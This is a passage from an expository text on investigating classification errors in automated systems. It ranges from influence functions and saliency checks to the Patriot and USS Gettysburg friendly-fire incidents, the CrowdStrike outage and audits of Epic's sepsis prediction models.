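Some errors start with particular training examples, such as mislabelled images. The most direct test is to remove an example, retrain the network, and see whether the error disappears, but nobody can do this for millions of examples one by one. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to estimate the effect without retraining:

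influence = −∇*L*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(train)

Here ∇*L*(test) and ∇*L*(train) describe how the losses on the misclassified image and on the training example change with the network's parameters, and *H* is the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. If the influence is positive, giving the training example more weight would make the error worse.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that influence-function estimates of how much each training example affected a prediction are often inaccurate for deep networks. The estimates are more useful for choosing which examples to inspect, and engineers can then retrain the model without the whole suspicious group. The method also requires the original training data and can't identify examples missing from it. If no training image showed a person pushing a bicycle, the most influential images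 might be correctly labeled images of ordinary cyclists.

### Heat maps and their tests

A heat map highlights the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the label most. Many methods produce the map by calculating how much the label's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. A map can look convincing without reflecting what the network has learned, so one that highlights the wheels in an image wrongly labeled "bicycle" may not explain the error.

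*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a network's learned parameters with random numbers to test whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. A useful map should then change completely. With some methods, including guided backpropagation, the map hardly changed, because it mainly traced the edges in the picture. Simple gradients and the popular Grad-CAM method passed the test.

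An explanation method can pass a test and still be bad at finding unknown faults. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers to use particular shortcuts and tested whether explanation methods revealed them. The methods did badly when the user didn't know which shortcut to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some methods also pointed to a shortcut in classifiers that did not use it.

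An investigator can therefore use a heat map to form hypotheses and test them by altering the image. If the map for an X-ray highlights the metal marker, the investigator can cover the marker and see whether the score for pneumonia falls. Covering an area of the same size elsewhere is a useful control, because a black patch makes any X-ray unfamiliar and might change the score for that reason alone.

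### Using laboratory results in a real investigation

Published experiments are most useful for choosing what to test. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, for instance, found that detectors often miss people seen from the side, and the woman in the Tempe crash was side-on to the car. But they tested camera images, while Uber's software classified objects using lidar. Their result is a reason to test Uber's own classifier with people at different angles, but it doesn't show how that classifier behaved in the crash. Even the direction of an effect may differ between systems. In unlit conditions, reflective clothing helped the Mazda but not the Honda.

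Investigators should also start from the conditions of the accident and change them one at a time. In the Philadelphia crash, Ford's software gave the stopped car a confidence of 0, and the darkness, the angle of the car, or both may have been the reason. Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigators drove the same model towards a parked car 50 times in each of four conditions and counted how often the software detected it in time.

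| Parked car | Detected by day | Detected at night |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 49 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| At an angle | 47 of 50 | 12 of 50 |

Darkness had little effect on detection when the car was straight, and the car's angle had little effect by day. But when the car was angled at night, either daylight or a straight car would have restored most of the detections, so both factors are causes of the failure. A standard test that varies one factor under otherwise ideal conditions would find neither cause.

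Varying a factor in small steps also helps. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) used 590,400 pictures of household objects, taken at five-degree intervals, to study where models become unstable. If a classifier fails only between 40 and 50 degrees and the car in the accident was at 20, the angle is probably not the explanation, even though investigators might have blamed it after a coarser test.

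If a car detects the obstacle in 20 out of 20 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A manufacturer that cannot reproduce a failure in a few runs has therefore not shown that the classifier works in those conditions.

A laboratory result about a classifier covers only one part of the system. Even if better training images had let Ford's software recognise the stopped car, its cruise control would still have been subject to the rule that made it ignore stationary vehicles at high speed.

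## Fixed rule libraries compared with learned models

Ford's engineers wrote the rule about stationary vehicles, so the company could explain what the rule did and why it was there. Nobody can explain a learned classifier's decision in this way, which suggests that rules are easier to investigate. Military identification systems are a good test of this because they have used written rules for decades and some of their errors have killed people.

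### Matching radar signals against a library

A radar warning receiver on an aircraft detects radars and shows the pilot which ones are dangerous. It records the frequency, arrival time and other properties of each radar pulse. Pulses from several radars arrive mixed together, so software has to sort them by source before it can identify the radars. *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (2026) describes this sorting as the first and most critical stage. The receiver then compares each sorted group of pulses with a library of known radars and other transmitters.

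Suppose that a library contains these two entries (the numbers are invented).

| Entry | Frequency (gigahertz) | Time between pulses (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-guidance radar | 9.10 to 9.40 | 180 to 220 |
| Ship's navigation radar | 9.30 to 9.50 | 500 to 900 |

A signal at 9.25 gigahertz with 200 microseconds between pulses matches only the guidance radar. If the radar's owners introduce a new operating mode at 9.35 gigahertz with 480 microseconds between pulses, the frequency fits both library entries but the interval fits neither, so the receiver reports an unknown emitter. An investigator who has the signal and the library can find the reason in minutes, because 480 is well above the guidance radar's upper limit of 220 microseconds.

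Widening the entry, say to between 180 and 600 microseconds, would make it match the new mode. It would also match an ordinary ship's radar at 9.35 gigahertz with 550 microseconds between pulses. That radar still matches its own entry, so the receiver has to report the signal as ambiguous or use another rule to choose between the two entries. If that rule always prefers the more dangerous emitter, pilots will get false alarms near busy ports.

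A simple learned model might store the average of its training signals for each class and choose the nearest. Let the averages be 9.25 gigahertz and 200 microseconds for the guidance radar, and 9.40 gigahertz and 700 microseconds for the ship's radar. If a difference of 0.1 gigahertz or 100 microseconds counts as one unit, the distances from the new mode to the two averages are

*d*(guidance) = √(1.0² + 2.8²) ≈ 3.0

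*d*(ship) = √(0.5² + 2.2²) ≈ 2.3

The model therefore labels a missile-guidance radar as a ship's navigation radar. If its raw scores are the negative squared distances, softmax converts them into a 98 per cent probability for the navigation radar, and the pilot has no indication that the signal is unfamiliar.

Most of this difference comes from the library's ability to return no match, and engineers can give a learned model the same ability. They could have it reject any signal more than 1.5 units from both averages. It would then report the new mode as unknown, but it would also reject an ordinary ship's radar with 900 microseconds between pulses, which is 2 units from its class average. A library can also fail to flag a new signal. If the new mode had used 600 microseconds between pulses, it would have matched the original entry for the ship's radar exactly, and the receiver would have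 reported a ship.

An "unknown" result can also originate before the signal is compared with the library. If the receiver misses every second pulse from the guidance radar in its ordinary mode, the interval appears to be 400 microseconds and matches no library entry. An investigator with only the final report might blame an outdated library. *Physics-guided deep metric learning* lists missing pulses among the main obstacles to sorting, along with stray pulses, overlapping signals and radars that deliberately vary their timing. Investigators need the original pulses to rule out these problems.

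### Keeping a library up to date

US Air Force specialists study intelligence on enemy radars and jammers, then configure warning equipment to recognise and respond to them. The Air Force calls this configuration reprogramming. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes how reprogramming can mean new data, software or firmware, or a change to a switch or dial on the equipment. An investigator therefore needs to know which version of the library an aircraft carried and how its controls were set.

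A library is only as current as the intelligence used to build it. If an enemy radar acquires a new mode after an update, a working receiver can still fail to identify the radar. An entry can also become wrong when the facts it records change, as with the outdated database record reportedly behind the strike on the school in Minab.

Engineers hope that learned methods will cope better with radars that change their signals often, and will detect differences too fine for a table of ranges. *BladeSEI*, a collection of recordings released in November 2026, includes a test of the second idea, in which the task was to tell apart 12 transmitters of the same model that sent the same kinds of pulse. All 12 would have the same frequency and interval ranges in a library, so only small imperfections in the hardware could distinguish them.

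The test used up to 1,000 pulses from each transmitter, 80 per cent for training and the rest for testing, with artificial noise added. When the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, a ResNet neural network achieved an average F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.71 on plain pulses and 0.57 on pulses that sweep across frequencies. An Inception network scored 0.31 and 0.44. These scores are well above guesswork, but all the pulses came from a single recording session, so they do not show whether the networks would recognise the same transmitters on another day.

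The networks were also never tested on a transmitter outside the set of twelve. *Physics-guided deep metric learning* argues that classifiers trained on a closed list inherently fail when the number of emitters is unknown or changing, as is normal for an aircraft over hostile territory.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

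An RAF Board of Inquiry worked out how this had happened, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings. The computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. One of these was the lack of a reply from identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft automatically answers a radio signal to show that it is friendly. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent.

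The rules worked as written. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met Patriot's criteria, in which case the error was a predictable result of the rules. The published summary does not give the criteria, so outsiders can't check whether a narrower version would have excluded this descent.

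An encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) reply from the Tornado would have prevented both the misclassification and the launch. The coalition used an encrypted form of IFF, Mode 4, and an unencrypted form, Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 signals, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's equipment had passed a ground check in Mode 4 before the flight, but the Board found no firm evidence that it had answered any signal during the mission. The Board thought a power failure was the most likely explanation, and found that the cockpit might not display some failures of this kind.

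The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and, according to FlightGlobal, were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had taught them little about recognising false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they saw little of the wider air picture. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and their skill at keeping track of everything else in the air had declined.

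The Board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Written criteria make this kind of counterfactual fairly easy to test, because an investigator can apply them to each point on a track. But the Tornado's track ended when the missile hit it, so the Board must have assumed the rest of its route.

The automated classification was a direct cause of the shootdown. The crew fired in self-defence because their screen showed a missile coming straight towards them, and they would not have had that reason to fire if the track had been marked as an aircraft. The IFF failure was equally necessary to the shootdown, since a reply would have prevented the launch. The Board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them. The defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft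 while following its rules of engagement, and that no single cause was to blame.

### Rare threats and a second shootdown

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance over the whole war. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. If each sortie counts as one opportunity for a false alarm, the system's specificity was about 99.995 per cent. Yet two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft, a rate that the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Low base rates therefore cause the same difficulty for written rules as for learned classifiers.

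The Board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. It recommended giving operators more control.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* how the F/A-18 was shot down. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. The computers stayed in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare, but in automatic mode the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's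 own seeker found the F/A-18.

The danger in this accident came from using standby and the automatic mode together, when the officer either did not know or did not remember what would happen. The order to use standby was meant to make the system safer, and the automatic mode worked as its designers intended. The false track did not belong to the F/A-18, so the computer did not, strictly speaking, misclassify the aircraft. Someone who studied only the classification rules would therefore not have found the cause.

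### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two of the Navy's own F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea. One missile hit an aircraft after its crew had ejected, and the other passed about one or two plane-lengths behind its target. A year later, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) listed three contributing factors: the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of its strike group, people on board had not done enough to correct one another's mistakes, and the group had lacked cohesion.

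This summary leaves out the equipment problems, which The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* covers at length. The cruiser's IFF system had several intermittent faults. At times it displayed old data or failed to match its replies with tracks from other sensors. Link 16, a network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also been unreliable for weeks. It had gone down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The people on watch did not know that IFF was not working.

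Other sources of information were also poor. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead had radar problems. Yemen's Houthi movement had attacked the group with drones and cruise missiles a few hours earlier. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Super Hornets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and that the team in the combat information centre believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles.

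Automated classification seems to have contributed less here than in the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot computer displayed the symbol for a missile, whereas Gettysburg's systems failed to identify the aircraft as friendly, and people then judged it to be a threat. Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "wrong" given all the information available to him. They also found that Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its group, and that the officer in charge of the battle watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

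The Aviationist also writes that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF malfunction it describes in the same article. The Navy may have meant that the faults do not excuse the decision. But the software problem that affected IFF was also present on other ships, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting such deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system these ships use. Because the Navy blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions, an outsider can't tell how much weight it gave to the equipment faults.

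The case also shows a limit of reject options. An "unknown" label may correctly reflect the system's evidence, but the people who read it still have to decide what the object is. After a night of missile attacks, Gettysburg's crew had a strong expectation of what an unknown object approaching the group would be. Designers who add an "unknown" category therefore need to give operators some way to resolve it, such as a warning that IFF has failed.

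### CrowdStrike's missing value

Rules can also fail without producing a wrong label. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to one of the update's new patterns, which the company's engineers had written to detect attacks. The pattern required the software to check a 21st input value, but the software supplied only 20. It therefore tried to read memory beyond the end of the input list, and Windows crashed.

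The mismatch had existed since February. Nobody noticed because every earlier pattern, including those in the automated tests, accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to look for one. The program that checked new patterns also assumed there would be 21 values. Supplying the missing value, checking the length of the list, or testing a pattern with a specific 21st value could each have prevented the outage.

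CrowdStrike published this analysis after 18 days, faster than the investigations of Uber's and Ford's systems. The company had the code, the patterns and the memory records from crashed computers, and the update reliably produced the same crash. The product also includes learned models, but CrowdStrike states that they are separate from the patterns in the update. Someone who knew only that an AI security product had crashed might have wrongly started by examining the learned models.

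### Early-warning scores in hospitals

Accident investigations cannot establish whether fixed rules or learned models make fewer errors, because they start from cases in which something went wrong. To find out, researchers need to run both on the same inputs. Hospitals are well suited to such tests because they record patients' vital signs and what happened to the patients afterwards.

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the UK's Royal College of Physicians introduced in 2012, gives points for abnormal vital signs. A patient who breathes 22 times a minute gets 2 points. An oxygen saturation of 95 per cent, a pulse of 105 and a systolic blood pressure of 108 add 1 point each. If everything else is normal, the total is 5, which is enough to require an urgent review. If a patient collapsed and the score had not raised an alarm, an investigator could add up the points by hand and see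 which readings had fallen just short of a limit. This patient, for instance, would have scored only 3 with a breathing rate of 20.

In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared how well three simple scores of this kind and three commercial models predicted whether a patient would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. They applied all six to records from 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system between 2019 and 2023. The table gives each score's area under the curve (AUC).

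| Score | Kind | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| eCART | Commercial AI model | 0.895 |
| NEWS2 (a revision of NEWS) | Simple points score | 0.831 |
| NEWS | Simple points score | 0.829 |
| Rothman Index | Commercial AI model | 0.828 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Commercial AI model | 0.808 |
| Modified Early Warning Score | Simple points score | 0.757 |

The best model, eCART, was clearly better than any of the simple scores, but the other two commercial models did no better than NEWS. When the researchers set each threshold to catch the same share of deteriorating patients as a NEWS of 5, about one eCART alarm in six was correct, compared with one in 16 for the Epic index. Replacing NEWS with a learned model could therefore make a hospital's predictions much better or somewhat worse, depending on the model.

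Edelson and Churpek helped to develop eCART, and Edelson has a financial interest in the company that sells it, so an independent team ought to repeat the study. The scores may also have influenced the outcome, because doctors decide who goes to intensive care and may have taken a score into account if they could see it at the time. The study measured prediction and didn't test whether earlier alarms saved lives.

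### Signatures against learned detectors

Computer security has a longer history of such comparisons. A signature is a pattern, such as a sequence of bytes, that identifies a known attack or malicious program. In *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables* (2001), Schultz, Eskin and colleagues collected 3,265 malicious programs and 1,001 harmless ones. They repeatedly set aside a fifth of the programs, used the rest to generate signatures and train several classifiers, and tested both on the set-aside fifth.

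| Method | Malicious programs detected | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 34% | 0% |
| Best learned classifier by detection rate | 98% | 6% |

This test was bound to favour the learned classifiers, because the signatures came from other programs and could match a new program only if it shared code with them. The experiment deliberately used new programs, since new attacks are the main weakness of signatures. But the results don't show that signatures are bad at recognising the known attacks people write them for.

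False alarms are just as important. If one program in 1,000 on an office network is malicious, only about 1.6 per cent of the learned classifier's alarms would be correct. The signatures raised no false alarms in a sample of 1,001 and might be almost free of them, but that result is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. A security team could reasonably prefer the signatures, even though they missed two thirds of new malicious programs, if the classifier produced more alarms than the team could check.

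*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) examined why so few organisations used machine learning to detect network intrusions despite years of promising research. Besides the burden of false alarms, it emphasised the difficulty of interpreting the results. An analyst can see from a matching signature which attack to look for, but a model trained to recognise normal traffic only flags activity as unusual, so the analyst still has to find out whether it is an attack or something harmless, such as a new printer. Both the software and the attacks have changed so much since these studies that their numbers are a poor guide to current products, but the reasoning about base rates and interpretation still applies.

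Tests that compare a working library of radar emitters with a learned model on the same signals are hard to find, perhaps partly because armed forces keep their libraries secret. *BladeSEI* compares neural networks with a simpler learned method, which labels a pulse using the five most similar training pulses, but not with a rule library. The public evidence that learned receivers outperform libraries in combat is therefore weaker than the evidence for the claims about eCART.

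### Are rules easier to investigate?

Fixed rules make it easier to explain why a system gave a particular label. The RAF Board could say that the Tornado's descent met Patriot's criteria, and the NTSB could check the hand-written rules in Uber's test car against its log. Nobody can read a neural network's parameters this way. Explainable labels can also help operators during an engagement. According to Hawley, the Army now teaches Patriot crews how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification.

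Someone can read every rule in a library and still not understand what the rules do together. A library of 200 rules has 19,900 pairs that might interact, and the F/A-18 was lost because an automatic firing mode, an order about launchers and a false track combined. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, which is essentially the same coverage problem that makes learned classifiers hard to verify.

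A rule can also remain in use after the reason for it no longer applies. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that they had adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for defending against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was supposed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly objects and a high tolerance for mistakes. Patriot works lower down, where there are many aircraft and objects are much easier to confuse. Someone could have read all of the logic without learning that it was designed for different conditions.

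In this case people had recorded the danger. Studies that Hawley contributed to during Patriot's development found its automatic logic too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first advised against using the automatic mode, but changed course after the 1991 Gulf War, when the mode appeared to work well against Iraqi missiles. Hawley set out his warnings in a 1992 paper, and a technical specialist from the Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns later told him that it had predicted everything. An investigator who wants to know why a limit exists may have to look for old studies and retired engineers, and then ask why nobody acted on that knowledge.

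A more practical obstacle is that people can read a rule only if they are allowed to see it, and the full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* records that the Tornado inquiry took 12 months. The delays came from a study of the aircraft's IFF system and from American technical data in a format that British systems had difficulty reading. Written criteria are also of limited help if nobody recorded the inputs. The Defense Science Board could see secret material, but it still wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

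A learned classifier can be easier to investigate than a neglected rule library in some respects. If its developers have kept the parameters and training data, investigators can rerun it on thousands of altered inputs and look for the training examples that caused the error. Some learned models are also readable. For instance, anyone can follow the conditions in a small decision tree, even though a training algorithm chose them. Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should use readable models for important decisions because they are often about as accurate as opaque ones. That claim about accuracy seems more plausible for a table of vital signs than for camera images. But even a readable tree doesn't explain why a limit has a particular value, except that it suited the training data.

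### Systems that combine both

CrowdStrike's product, like many modern threat detectors, uses both learned models and hand-written patterns. The effect depends on how designers combine the two. Suppose a set of rules and a learned model make independent errors at the following invented rates.

| Alarm raised by | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 80% | 99.9% |
| Learned model alone | 90% | 99% |
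| Either one | 98% | 98.9% |
| Only both together | 72% | 99.999% |

If either the rule library or the learned model can raise the alarm, the system misses few threats but has slightly more false alarms than the learned model alone. If both must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but more than a quarter of threats get through. In practice, the combined figures are usually less extreme because a stealthy attack that matches no rule may also look normal to the learned model.

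The combination also affects what an investigator can conclude from a counterfactual test. When either component can raise the alarm, a missed threat means that both failed, and correcting either one would have prevented the miss. If both components raised a false alarm, correcting only one would not have prevented it, as in the earlier example of the two braking rules. The log therefore has to record each component's output as well as the final alarm.

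Designers can also build written knowledge into a learned model. *Physics-guided deep metric learning* does this for sorting radar pulses by adding knowledge of radar-signal physics to a neural network. It reports that this improves results in some conditions and worsens them in others. A rule that holds for most radars can presumably mislead the network about the exceptions.

Another common arrangement tries the rules first and passes only what they cannot identify to a learned model. A warning receiver could look up familiar radars in its library and leave the unknown signals to a neural network. Every update to the library changes the mix of signals that reaches the network. If the new entries cover the easiest of the unknown signals, the network's accuracy will fall even though the network is unchanged. Investigators who examine only the network will not find the reason.

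## Audits of systems in use

Auditors collect many cases in which a system was running, including those in which nothing went wrong. They determine the correct classification for each case and count how often the system was wrong. This gives an error rate, which cannot be calculated from a single accident. Two auditors can report very different rates for the same system if they define a correct classification differently, or if one counts patients and the other counts alerts.

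### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019.

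The researchers identified patients with sepsis by combining federal surveillance criteria with a second definition, which required a diagnostic code plus signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. The counts below come from their published figures.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
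|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model's sensitivity was 33 per cent, its specificity 83 per cent and its positive predictive value 12 per cent. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Clinicians had already given most of the 843 flagged patients antibiotics in time. The model could have improved treatment only for the other 183, and a hospital would have had to check about 38 alerts to find each of them.

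Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model, as a hospital should before using it. It also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

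The choice of threshold doesn't explain the result. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, a higher one would have missed even more patients, and the AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. The argument about tuning is stronger, and later studies partly support it.

### Why the first version did badly

Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, blamed Epic's definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic developed the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis, and each AUC could be right for its own definition. But a hospital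 wants to find patients whose sepsis its staff have not yet recognised.

A second Michigan team tested a related explanation. The original model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, and a doctor who orders antibiotics or a blood culture usually suspects an infection already. A model that uses such orders can score well without giving the doctor new information, much as the pneumonia classifier in Zech and colleagues' study benefited from information about which hospital an X-ray came from. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes the test, which covered 77,000 adult patients, nearly 5 per cent of whom had sepsis. The researchers calculated how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, using three cut-off times.

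| Scores included | Patient with sepsis ranked higher |
|---|---|
| All scores during the stay | 87% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The model and the hospital stayed the same, so the large falls must come from the change in timing. Some of the decline would probably occur with any model, since patients are harder to tell apart before their symptoms are clear. But doctors need a warning at that stage, so the last figure is still the most relevant to them.

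Santoro gives a third explanation, that the model missed cases because staff at Michigan had entered laboratory values and vital signs late or in fields it couldn't read, not because its inference was faulty. The researchers did not explain the result this way. Epic's second version later did better than the first when the two ran side by side on Michigan's records, which suggests that poor records were not the main problem.

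The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems of very sick people. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of these factors. Michigan Medicine treats many complex cases, so its result may have been worse than the average hospital's.

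A rise in alerts is harder to interpret than a fall in accuracy, because a count of alerts doesn't show how many were correct. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis model's alerts because nurses reported too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that distribution shift could have caused the increase, since the model had learned from patients without COVID-19. But more than a quarter of patients in the hospital's first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct.

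### The second version

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. Epic released this second version in 2022. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. The second combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust its parameters using data from their own past patients.

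Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the model in 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model first. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics for a suspected infection and the patient's organ function had worsened by a set amount. At each site, they chose the threshold at which the model would catch 60 per cent of the cases.

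| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Threshold | AUC | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

The first version ran silently on the same patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second version outperformed it at every site. But the first version did better at its best site than the second did in Michigan, so the hospital can matter as much as the version. The thresholds also differed widely, so a hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 without checking it locally might miss many more patients than it expected.

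The second version also seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. This is probably the most important improvement, given how badly the first version did in a similar test.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the researchers calculated the sensitivity of 60 per cent without patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. In Michigan these patients were 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model's sensitivity there falls to about 42 per cent.

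As with the early-warning scores at Yale, the alerts may have influenced the outcome. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which count towards classifying the patient as having sepsis. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the sites switched models, so a large effect is unlikely. Missed cases are harder to rule out, because a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated is counted as not having it.

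Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided the first difficulty by studying the second version of Epic's sepsis model while it ran at three hospitals near Boston with its scores hidden from doctors. Their preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, covers 31,951 hospital stays and uses the model as Epic supplies it, without local tuning.

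A sepsis prediction model is usually evaluated using one score per patient, which is the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. With this method, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for each correct one. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated it hour by hour, checking whether each recent score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each correct one.

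The usual method favours the model in two ways. It does not penalise alerts that come days too early in patients with sepsis, and it gives the model little time to raise false alarms in patients without sepsis, half of whom left within 4.7 hours. The hourly method may be somewhat too harsh. It calculates the AUC separately for each hour after admission, so it gives the model no credit for predicting higher risk soon after patients arrive, when sepsis is most common.

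The four-system study also evaluated individual scores and reported an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Local tuning may explain some of the difference, as Epic's 2021 reply would suggest, but the two teams' methods are too different to tell how much.

Many hospitals silence a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell further, to 0.53. A false alert at noon can suppress a correct one at 6 p.m. The silence did not change the model's scores, so an investigator who examined only the model would not discover this kind of miss.

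Neither study tested whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Few medical devices receive this much independent testing. Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which does not require the maker to test them on patients first. Researchers studying how these devices perform after clearance often have to rely on recalls.

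*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) searched the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of recalls for 950 AI devices that the agency had cleared. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Manufacturers attributed 109 of these recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function. A diagnostic or measurement error does not necessarily come from the learned part of a device, since a faulty sensor or an ordinary programming mistake can also produce a wrong measurement.

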